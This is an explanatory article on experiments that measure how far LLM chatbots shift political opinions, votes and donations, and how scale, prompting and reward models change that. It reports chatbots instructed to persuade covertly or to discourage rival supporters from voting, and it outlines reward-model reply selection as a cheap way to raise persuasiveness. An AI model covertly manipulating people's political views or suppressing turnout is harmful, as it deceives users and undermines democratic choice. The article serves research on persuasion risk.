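# Political persuasion by large language models, and how experiments tell it apart from polarization

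## How an experiment on chatbots and political opinion works

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge amount of text to produce new text. A chatbot built on one, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can discuss almost any topic, including politics. In recent years, political scientists and psychologists have had many thousands of people discuss a policy or a candidate with such a chatbot, and have compared their opinions before and after. Most of these experiments aim to measure persuasion, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, define as altering someone's "belief, position or opinion on a specific matter". Others measure how people feel about their political opponents after the chat, or what they think those opponents believe. Most of the experiments follow the same basic design.

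### A study from start to finish

Ruth, a hypothetical participant, is a Democrat who signs up for a paid online survey. She gives her age, education and party, then reads the statement "Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $17 an hour." Below it is a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), which she sets to 70. That number records her attitude, meaning her favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, in this case a policy. The slider is an attitude scale, a set of possible answers with numbers attached.

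Studies usually ask several related questions and average the answers, so that misreading one question affects the result less. Answers of 60, 70 and 80, for example, give a score of 70. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used three questions on a 0-to-100 scale for each political issue. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used three questions on a seven-point scale. Its immigration questions covered border spending, the number of immigrants the country should admit, and the rules for businesses that sponsor visas.

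Next, the survey software randomly assigns Ruth, with equal odds, to one of two groups. The treatment group will discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot that argues against raising it, and the control group will chat about something else. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Some researchers randomize separately within blocks of similar people to make the groups more alike. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used blocks of people who shared a party and gave the same answer about trusting AI, which kept the groups balanced on both.

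A chatbot's behavior in an experiment depends on its system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation and that the user does not see. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) published theirs in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs, the prompt instructed the model to persuade the user to vote yes (or no, for other participants). It also included the user's own 0-to-100 rating of legalization and instructions to keep replies short, in everyday language, and ideally under 200 words.

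Experiments differ in how much participants know about the chatbot's purpose. In the experiments behind *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers prompted the model to get participants to sign a petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and disclosed its instructions only in the debriefing. Nature Asia's summary of the same research (2025) describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, which appears to conflict with what Lin and colleagues told them. Even without being told, participants could probably guess the chatbot's purpose after three rounds of argument for one candidate.

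The conversations are short. Lin and colleagues allowed three rounds, and Argyle and colleagues required six turns. Hackenburg and colleagues let people stop after two turns or continue for up to ten, and the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then answer the same questions again. Ruth sees the minimum-wage statement a second time and now sets the slider to 58.

Some studies survey participants again later. Hackenburg and colleagues did so after a month, and Kim and colleagues after at least four weeks. Kim and colleagues presented the second survey as an unrelated study so that fewer people would connect it with the chat and try to repeat their earlier answers. Some participants never come back, and those who do may differ from those who don't. As a pessimistic check, Lin and colleagues assumed the chat had no lasting effect on people who didn't return, and reused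 the answers they had given before it.

### What the control group is for

Ruth's answer moved 12 points, but that alone doesn't show that the chatbot changed her mind. She might have read the question more carefully the second time, or talked herself into doubt while typing out her reasons. The change could also be purely statistical, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, whatever happened in between. Many of these studies are counter-attitudinal, meaning that the chatbot argues against the view the participant already holds, so this drift toward the middle looks the same as persuasion.

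The control condition, which is whatever the untreated participants do instead, is used to estimate how much opinion would have changed without the persuasive chat. Suppose support for the wage rise starts at an average of 55 in both groups. After the chats, it is 48 in Ruth's group and 53 in the control group. Support would have fallen by 2 points without the persuasive chat, as it did in the control group. The remaining difference of 5 points (53 minus 48) is the treatment effect, the average change across the group caused by assignment to the persuasive chat. The effect on Ruth herself is unknowable, since nobody can observe her in the control group as well.

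A good control differs from the treatment only in the factor under study. Argyle and colleagues had control participants either chat with the model about board games or read a message about them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used impressions of autumn as the control topic. For the ballot question, Lin and colleagues had the control chatbot argue that cats are better than dogs, so that both groups talked with a persuasive chatbot and only the subject differed. Giving both groups similar tasks also helps with demand effects, where participants guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. Kim and colleagues argue that if everyone has a political chat with an AI, it is harder for participants to work out which answer the researchers hope for from their group. They concede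 that this does not rule out demand effects.

Some comparison groups are not neutral, which changes what an effect means. In their election experiments, Lin and colleagues compared a chatbot arguing for one candidate with a chatbot arguing for the rival. If the two groups end 6 points apart, each chatbot may have moved people 3 points toward its candidate, or one may have moved them all 6. The before-and-after answers suggest which happened, but there is no untreated group to confirm it. Kim and colleagues compared their results with a chatbot that claims to belong to the participant's own party and agrees with them, because they reasoned that most political talk is like that. A "reduction" in their study is therefore relative to a pleasant chat with an ally, and part of it could come from that chat pushing people the other way.

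### Reading the numbers

Chance may have put a few more persuadable people into one group than into the other, so the 5 points are an estimate. Researchers report it with a confidence interval, a range that shows how far off the estimate could reasonably be. With 200 people in each group and realistic variation in how much individuals change their views, the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 8 points. If the researchers repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

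Researchers can narrow the interval by recruiting more people or by also asking the question before the chat. Quadrupling both groups to 800 would halve the interval, to roughly 3.5 to 6.5. Asking beforehand helps because people's opinions differ from one another far more than they change in a ten-minute chat, and a researcher who knows the starting points can subtract most of that variation. If this invented study had asked its question only after the chat, the interval with 200 people per group would have run from just above 0 to nearly 10.

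A percentage point is one hundredth of a whole and differs from a percentage change. If support for a measure goes from 40% to 44% of voters, it has risen by 4 percentage points, but by 10 percent of its former level. Persuasion researchers use the term in two ways. Hackenburg and colleagues apply it to steps on their 0-to-100 scale, so the invented effect above would be 5 percentage points. Argyle and colleagues convert to percentage points from a measure on which a person could move by at most 2 units, so 0.1 units count as 5 percentage points. Elsewhere, as in election results, percentage points refer to a share of people. If everyone moves up 5 points on the 0-to-100 scale and everyone above 50 votes yes, a group who all started at 48 switches from unanimous no to unanimous yes, but a group who all started at 20 still votes no.

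The standard deviation measures how widely a set of answers spreads around its average. If half of a group answers 30 and the other half 70, the average is 50, everyone is 20 away from it, and the standard deviation is 20. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation lets researchers compare effects measured on different scales, such as a 100-point slider and a five-point questionnaire. The usual version is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers within the groups. If answers about the minimum wage have a standard deviation of 25, the 5-point effect gives a d of 0.2.

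The value of d depends on who is in the sample. Among people who nearly agree at the start, the standard deviation might be 10, and the same 5 points would give a d of 0.5. The value also depends on which standard deviation is used. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* divides each person's change by the standard deviation of answers before the chat. It is safest to report an effect in several units, as Velez and colleagues do. They give standard deviations, steps on a five-point scale, and percentage points on a question they treat as a yes-or-no ballot.

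### Four answers that can move separately

So far Ruth has answered one kind of question. Suppose the survey asks her four kinds, before and after.

The first is her own position on the minimum wage. The second is her warmth toward each party, measured on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). The third is how she thinks Democrats and Republicans would each rate the minimum-wage statement. Kim and colleagues asked all three before and after the chat, in nearly these words, about a statement summarizing each participant's own view. The fourth is whether she respects people who disagree with her. It comes from *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, in which Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) asked people how far they agreed with sentences such as "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation". They call this attitude democratic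 reciprocity, a willingness to give opponents the same hearing one would want for oneself. Researchers have tended to ask this question only after the chat. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but without an earlier answer, researchers can't calculate how much any one person changed. In this invented example, Ruth answers it both before and after the chat, also on a scale from 0 to 100.

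The table gives her answers before the chat and after four different conversations she might have had.

| Question | Before | After chat A | After chat B | After chat C | After chat D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own position | 70 | **58** | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Warmth toward Democrats / Republicans | 75 / 30 | 75 / 30 | 75 / **42** | 75 / 30 | 75 / 30 |
| Where she places Democrats / Republicans | 85 / 25 | 85 / 25 | 85 / 25 | 85 / **45** | 85 / 25 |
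| Respect for those who disagree | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | **60** |

In chat A the model gives her figures on small employers. She finds them convincing but learns nothing about Republicans from them. This is persuasion in the strict sense, because her own attitude has moved toward the position the chatbot argued for. In chat B the model plays a friendly Republican, and she likes Republicans better without changing her view on wages. The gap between her two thermometer ratings falls from 45 (75 minus 30) to 33. That gap is affective polarization, how much warmer a person feels toward their own side than toward the other. In chat C she learns that many Republicans favour some increase. Her perceived issue polarization, the distance she sees between the parties on this issue, falls from 60 to 40, while her own view and her feelings don't change. After chat D she still disagrees with her opponents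 and dislikes their party, but she thinks their reasons are worth hearing.

Mixed cases are also possible. An irritating chatbot with good arguments could bring Ruth down to 58 on wages and make her colder toward Republicans. Sometimes one measure changes only because it is calculated from another. After chat A, Ruth is 33 points from where she places Republicans instead of 45, although she still places them at the same point.

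### Why it matters which answer moved

People differ in which survey answers they want to change. A campaign against the wage rise would be content with chat A and would hardly care if Ruth still detested Republicans. But it would want to know more than her attitude, since with a score of 58 she still leans toward the measure. Lin and colleagues therefore asked separate questions about candidate preference, likelihood of voting and the vote itself. More generally, Argyle and colleagues say that successful persuasion can mean a change in views of a policy, in views of the people who support or oppose it, or in behaviour.

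A bridge-building project is meant to produce chat B or chat D, and chat A may count as a failure of the project's rules. In a 2023 experiment of this kind, Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun regulation. In some pairs, they gave one person an AI assistant that suggested more polite or more understanding ways to phrase a message without altering its content. Persuasive effect is the wrong measure of success for such a project, because the researchers did not aim to change anyone's mind about guns and predicted beforehand that policy views would stay the same.

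Safety evaluators, who study what harm an AI system could do, have a third interest, which is how much a model can influence people in whatever direction its operator chooses. Several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked on *The Levers of Political Persuasion* and wanted to know whether larger models or special training would give powerful actors a new way to shape opinion. Velez and colleagues illustrate the worry with a case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could use its chatbot's system prompt to push a view far less noticeably. A measure of polarization would not reliably detect this influence, because a model that moved every user 10 points in the same direction would leave the gap between Democrats and Republicans unchanged.

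The meaning of "polarization" can vary even within a single paper. It can mean that individuals move toward the ends of the scale (attitude polarization, the opposite of moderation), that the averages of two groups move apart (group divergence), or either of the gaps calculated for Ruth above. In their abstract, Kim and colleagues use "issue polarization" for the distance people perceive between the parties, but other researchers use the same label for the extremity of a person's own view. Their methods section defines "attitude polarization" as movement away from the midpoint of the scale. Their supplement reverses the sign of this calculation and calls the result "Persuasion", so a participant who moves from 80 to 65 scores minus 15 on attitude polarization and plus 15 on persuasion. Neither score depends on which side the chatbot was arguing for.

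## How far people move toward the position a chatbot argues for

A change of opinion counts as persuasion only if it goes the way the chatbot argued. When the chatbot argues for a policy, that means a rise in support, and when it argues against one, a fall. The simplest formula is:

persuasion = *s* × (average answer in the treatment group − average answer in the control group)

Both averages come from the survey after the conversation. The sign *s* is +1 if the chatbot argues for a higher number on the scale and −1 if it argues for a lower one. In Ruth's invented experiment, the chatbot argued against the wage rise, so persuasion is −1 × (48 − 53), or 5 points. A negative result would mean the argument backfired.

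The sign *s* matters most in studies where the chatbot argues for a position with some participants and against it with others. Suppose a chatbot talks supporters of a policy down from 70 to 60 and opponents up from 30 to 40. Average support stays at 50, so an analyst who left out *s* would report no effect, even though the chatbot moved everyone by 10 points. Each participant therefore needs their own *s*. For control participants, it is the direction the chatbot would have argued if they had been in the treatment group.

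Published estimates usually come from a regression, a statistical method that relates an outcome to several factors at once. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran experiments that set chatbots against human persuaders. They model each participant's final answer on a 0-to-100 scale roughly like this:

final answer = constant + *b* × first answer + topic + group + *c* × number of earlier conversations + persuader + participant + chance

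The "group" term is the treatment effect, an estimate of how much higher people's final answers are after talking to a chatbot (or a debater) than after the control chat, if they started from the same answer on the same topic. The persuader and participant terms account for some debaters being better than others and some people being easier to move. Without them, forty chats by one gifted debater would count as forty independent pieces of evidence about debaters in general.

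### How the comparison group changes the number

The experiment by Lin and colleagues on the Massachusetts psychedelics question used two kinds of comparison, so its results show how much the choice of comparison matters. Among 99 strong opponents of legalization, those whose chatbot argued for it ended with support 14.8 points higher on the 0-to-100 scale than a control group that heard about cats and dogs. The 95% interval is wide, from 6.0 to 23.7, because there were so few people. Among 209 strong supporters, a chatbot arguing against legalization lowered support by 5.6 points compared with the same kind of control.

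The 193 people with views in between had no such control group. A chatbot argued for the position with some of them and against it with the others, and the two groups ended 22.7 points apart. This is the largest of the three figures, but it combines the effects of arguments in opposite directions. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 11 points, less than the strong opponents moved.

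The same middle group also ended 8.9 points apart on legalizing drugs in general, which their chatbots had not argued about directly. On cannabis the gap was 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. So the effect spread to a related opinion without making people more agreeable about every drug question.

Some studies compare the chatbot with an unrelated video instead of another chat. Their estimates include any effect of simply chatting with an AI, such as a good mood, so they may be somewhat larger.

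### Candidates and votes

Lin and colleagues ran their main experiments before the 2024 American presidential election (2,306 participants), the 2025 Canadian federal election (1,530) and the 2025 Polish presidential election (2,118). Participants placed themselves on a single scale between the two leading candidates, which in the United States ran from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump. They then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates.

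After the chats, people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot and those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 2.9 points apart (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7). With the standard version of the chatbot, the gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. As with the middle group in Massachusetts, each gap combines the effects of chatbots arguing for opposite sides.

The American average also includes people who already agreed with their chatbot. Someone who starts at 0 cannot move further toward Harris. Likely Trump voters had plenty of room to move, and those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward her. This is still modest compared with the shifts in the other countries. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that opposition voters shifted by 10 points or more in many cases across this research and a companion paper.

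In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues suggest that the American effect was so small because participants had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. One reviewer suspected that the research design might also have played a part. The Massachusetts result favours the first explanation, because Americans in the same election season moved much further on a less familiar subject. But a ballot question differs from a presidential candidate in many other ways, including how closely people tie it to their party.

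Nai and Vargiu, two of the reviewers, pointed out that a single scale between two candidates can't show what people think of either one. A score of 50 could mean that someone likes both candidates equally, dislikes both, or doesn't care. A Trump voter who moves from 90 to 86 may like Harris more or Trump less, and the difference matters for studying hostility between the parties. Nai and Vargiu also wondered whether forcing people to weigh one candidate against the other inflates the effect, though they accepted that an election forces the same choice.

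Lin and colleagues measured vote choice separately from the preference scale, by asking participants whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants choosing Harris by 3.1 percentage points compared with the pro-Trump chatbot, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 2.2 points. The gains in Canada were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and those in the first round of the Polish election were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

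The chatbots also had instructions to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the rival's supporters from voting. In the United States, Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher on a 0-to-100 scale after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher after talking with the pro-Harris one. More than half of the Trump supporters had already answered 100, which left little room for an increase. Neither chatbot made the other side's supporters significantly less likely to vote. In Canada, the standard chatbots produced no significant overall difference in turnout intentions on either side.

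All of these are stated intentions. The American experiment did not check whether anyone turned out or how they voted.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with video messages, which campaigns already use to persuade people. They surveyed 12,988 people in August 2025. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. Participants watched an unrelated video, watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the policy, or chatted with one of four language models that argued for it.

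The human video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points compared with the unrelated video. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and the least persuasive one, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8.

On the second issue, the chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and increased opposition by 13.6 points. They were meant to be compared with a human video here too, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues therefore took the video's effect from an earlier experiment of theirs, 9.7 points, and reweighted it to match the new participants, which lowered it to 5.9. The chatbots' effect was larger than either figure, though an estimate from another experiment is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

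The chats were also longer than the ads. The typical chat had seven turns and the chatbot wrote 614 words, several times what a speaker can fit into a one-minute video. The comparison therefore shows that a whole conversation persuades more than a whole advertisement, but not that a chatbot persuades more per minute than video. A campaign would also have to get voters to finish the chat.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on another 6,157 people, this time without a human video. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view of a policy. The table gives the effects in percentage points, averaged over the two issues.

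| Model | Both directions | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

A Claude model also came first on both issues in August. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is fairly reliable. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of people and Grok 4 moved 10.7%, a difference about three times the size of a typical chance fluctuation (the standard error). The order of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 is very uncertain, and their August predecessors ranked in the opposite order. Willingness to argue doesn't explain the ranking, because the models almost never refused, though in one conversation Claude declined to persuade the participant and discussed both sides instead.

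Every model was more persuasive when it argued for the policy than against it. The experiment can't establish whether language models argue more persuasively for liberal positions than conservative ones, because supporting either policy was also the liberal position. The audiences differed too, since the models argued for a policy only to its opponents and against it only to its supporters. Chen and colleagues say that conservatives in the sample may have been easier to move, that the recruitment website may attract an unusual kind of conservative, or that the pattern may be peculiar to these two issues. A test with more issues, including some where conservatives want a change, would at least separate the effect of arguing for a policy from the effect of arguing for a liberal position.

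### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

To test chatbots against stronger human competitors than a short video, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with a chatbot or a person, and were not told whether their partner was human. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Conversations about the policies typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

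The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and world championship debaters. The debaters could choose their issues and research them in advance, practiced for about an hour and a half with real participants, and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The chatbots still moved people 6.0 points further than the debaters did on the 0-to-100 scale. Across the first two experiments, the chatbots moved people by 13.9 points compared with the control chat, which suggests an effect of about 8 points for the debaters. No individual human persuader beat the chatbots' average.

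Some of the debaters then got a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past conversations, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The chatbots led these coached debaters by 4.1 points.

The most informative comparison involved slowing the chatbot down. Normally it answered in less than a second with 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made some chatbots wait about as long as a debater would and write messages of about the same length. The waiting was easy to arrange, but the models did not keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers changed the limit every day using this formula:

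next target = (debaters' average − *p* × model's average so far) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the planned conversations already completed. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and a model has averaged 61 halfway through. The next target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5, or 41 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

Limiting the chatbots to human speed and length reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points and left them roughly tied with the coached debaters. Their lead therefore depended on how much text they could deliver in the time available. Slowing the chatbots also made them seem more human to participants. A 294-word reply in under a second is a strong hint that nobody is typing it, so keeping the partner's identity secret can't have worked equally well in every group.

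Debaters' skill at persuading judges may not transfer to strangers in a paid survey, so the third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, received the topics a week in advance, and were paid £140 an hour. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points more than the control chat did, and the chatbots moved people 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5).

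The conversations took place in writing, between strangers. The canvassers normally speak to people, and the software prevented anyone from pasting in prepared text, as a real campaign worker probably would. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### From opinions to money

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that the effects of persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore measured donations in their fourth experiment. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus they had earned. The experiment compared AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

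Compared with a control chat, the chatbot, Claude Opus 4.6, raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), partly because the share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the canvassers, and partly because donors gave more.

These participants gave up real money, which makes it harder to dismiss the attitude changes as polite survey answers. But the sums were tiny and most people already approve of giving to a children's charity, so donating was a much smaller step than voting for the other party's candidate would be.

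### Persuasion by telephone

Spoken arguments might persuade differently from written ones, because listeners make assumptions about a speaker from the voice. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, describes an experiment led by the political scientist Ethan Busby and published in *PNAS*. In May and June 2025, about 4,300 American adults answered questions about government spending on national defence and on aid to the poor. An AI then telephoned them and tried to change their view on one of the two, in a voice that sounded either male or female.

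Earlier research mostly found that women have less political influence than men. But men and women may also argue differently, so it is hard to tell whether listeners respond to the speaker's gender or to the words. In this experiment, the chatbot's male and female voices ran on the same instructions, which kept the style of argument constant. On average, the voice's gender made no meaningful difference to how far people moved. Women who took the calls were more open to changing their minds than men, and people moved further on defence than on aid to the poor.

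*The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary, reports that female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with stereotypes about women, and that male-sounding voices had no such penalty. An average of nearly zero can hide this if female voices do a little better elsewhere, or if the penalty affects only some of the calls.

The experiment compares callers with one another, so it doesn't show whether a phone call persuades more than a written chat. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to a call or a chat, with the same arguments in both.

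### Why an earlier pooled analysis found a tie

The idea that chatbots are more persuasive than skilled humans is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no clear average difference between AI and human persuaders. It combined seven studies from 2023 to 2025, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The average difference, measured as Hedges' g (Cohen's d with a small correction for limited sample size), was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Positive values mean that the AI was more persuasive.

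This average measures the gap between AI and humans, so a value near zero means the two were about equally persuasive, not that either failed to persuade. For a rough comparison with the newer work, suppose answers in the British experiments had a standard deviation of 25 to 35 points. The chatbots' 6-point lead over the debaters would then be a d of about 0.17 to 0.24, well outside the pooled interval.

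The older studies tested something different. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, but five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already several years old. In seven of the 12, participants read a single message, usually of fewer than 200 words, and had no conversation. Some comparisons were not about politics, and two asked people how effective a message seemed instead of measuring opinion change. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, one of the studies they included, warns that a better-liked message does not necessarily change more minds.

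Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes the change since then to newer models and live conversation. That is probably right, but the pooled analysis supports it only weakly. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant differences when they tested the type of model, the format and the subject one at a time. A combined analysis of all three explained most of the variation and found conversations more persuasive than single messages, but it fitted five coefficients and a constant to 12 data points. It also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise, a problem Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn of.

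The group behind the advertising comparison provides better evidence for the effect of newer models. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on two earlier survey experiments in which chatbots and traditional campaign methods were equally persuasive, at an estimated cost of $48 to $75 per voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. Chen and colleagues report that their own earlier study, which used a Claude model from the previous generation in a nearly identical setting, found no significant difference between chatbot and human persuasion. With the 2025 models, the chatbots were more persuasive. The earlier study also supplied almost half of the participants in the pooled analysis.

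The experiments with slowed-down chatbots offer the best clue about the effect of live conversation. If a chatbot's advantage comes from long, immediate answers, that advantage can't appear in a study where everyone reads one short text. Anything but a near tie in such studies would be surprising.

### Putting the effects side by side

The next table lists the main results for chatbots, including one from the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which some participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

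| Experiment | Comparison group | Effect | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | Chatbot for the rival | 2.9 | Points, 0 to 100 |
| Lin and colleagues, Canadian candidates | Chatbot for the rival | 10.0 | Points, 0 to 100 |
| Lin and colleagues, Polish candidates | Chatbot for the rival | 9.9 | Points, 0 to 100 |
| Lin and colleagues, psychedelics, strong opponents | Chat about cats and dogs | 14.8 | Points, 0 to 100 |
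| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, British policies | Non-political chat | 13.9 | Points, 0 to 100 |
| Chen and colleagues, college tuition | Unrelated video | 20.3 | Percentage points of people |
| Chen and colleagues, minimum wage (August) | Unrelated video or blank page | 13.6 | Percentage points of people |
| Velez and colleagues, economic policy | Unmodified chatbot | 0.36 (or 21) | Standard deviations (or percentage points of people) |
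| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, donations | Non-political chat | 21.3 | Pence out of £1 |

The first five rows use the same scale, but each election result combines the effects of two rival chatbots, so it has to be halved to compare it with the other two results. Assuming the rival chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland, compared with 14 or 15 on psychedelics and British policies. Chatbots seem to move opinions about policies much further than preferences between candidates.

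Converting the effects to standard deviations allows a comparison with one more study. The regression results that Lin and colleagues published imply a standard deviation of about 42 points in the American candidate ratings and 37 in the Canadian and Polish ones. The gaps between rival chatbots are therefore roughly 0.07 standard deviations in the United States and 0.27 in the other two countries, or half that for a single chatbot. The American result looks even smaller on this scale because Americans' ratings were so spread out toward the two ends. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations.

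A change in the percentage of people who support a policy can't be converted reliably into either of these units, because it depends on how many participants start close to the line between opposing and supporting it. Velez and colleagues report both percentage points and standard deviations, and the ratio between the two differs across their results. In the open conversation, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations corresponded to 21 percentage points, or 58 per standard deviation. In the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations corresponded to 1 percentage point, or about 29 per standard deviation. The second ratio is based on a tiny, heavily rounded effect, so the true ratios may be closer, but neither would be safe to apply to a different question in a different sample.

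## What makes a chatbot's political arguments persuasive

How much a chatbot persuades people could depend on the size of the model, its training, its system prompt, or the information it has about the user. Hackenburg and colleagues varied all four in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. In three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed 707 political positions with 19 different models. The studies collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, because many took part more than once, and some summaries report the number of responses as the number of participants.

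The table shows how many points each change added to persuasion on the 0-to-100 attitude scale. For comparison, the average persuasive conversation moved people about 9 points more than the control condition did.

| Change | Compared with | Added persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | Trend across all models | 1.6 |
| Reward model, open models | Same models without it | 2.3 |
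| Reward model, commercial models | Same models without it | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations | Same models without it | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | No such information | 0.4 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 200-word message | 2.9 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 | 200-word message | 3.6 |

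### Larger models and better training

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations that went into its initial training. Their figures for open models, which anyone can download and modify, follow a simple rule:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which works out to 7.2 × 10²¹ training operations. The largest open model, a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters, took about 5,000 times as many.

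After this initial stage, companies train their models further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. This post-training differs from company to company and could hide the effect of scale, so the researchers gave the open models identical conversational training. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). The smallest model moved people by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7.

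Among models that kept their developers' post-training, larger ones were not clearly more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although outside estimates put both of those at several times its scale. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, the two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the 3.2 points that the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably attribute the gap to post-training, but OpenAI does not publish enough about either version to confirm this.

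### How a reward model picks replies

The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training meant to make models more persuasive. For one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. This had no measurable benefit, perhaps because many of those conversations were persuasive only because the participant was easy to persuade, and not because the chatbot's replies were worth copying.

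The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's possible replies. The researchers built it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict the participant's known final attitude from an unfinished conversation. Each time a participant sent a message, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the software sent the one with the best predicted outcome.

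Suppose Ruth, the invented participant from earlier, writes that nobody can live on $7.25 an hour. One draft reply warns of job losses, another describes the thin profits of small shops, and a third proposes tax credits for low earners instead. The reward model predicts that Ruth's support for the wage rise would end at 66 after the first, 63 after the second and 61 after the third. Because the chatbot is arguing against the rise, it sends her the third. After her next message the process repeats, with predictions based on the longer conversation.

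The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' average of 7.3. It raised a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a group with little money could use this method, and a company's safeguards on its own chatbot would not stop it.

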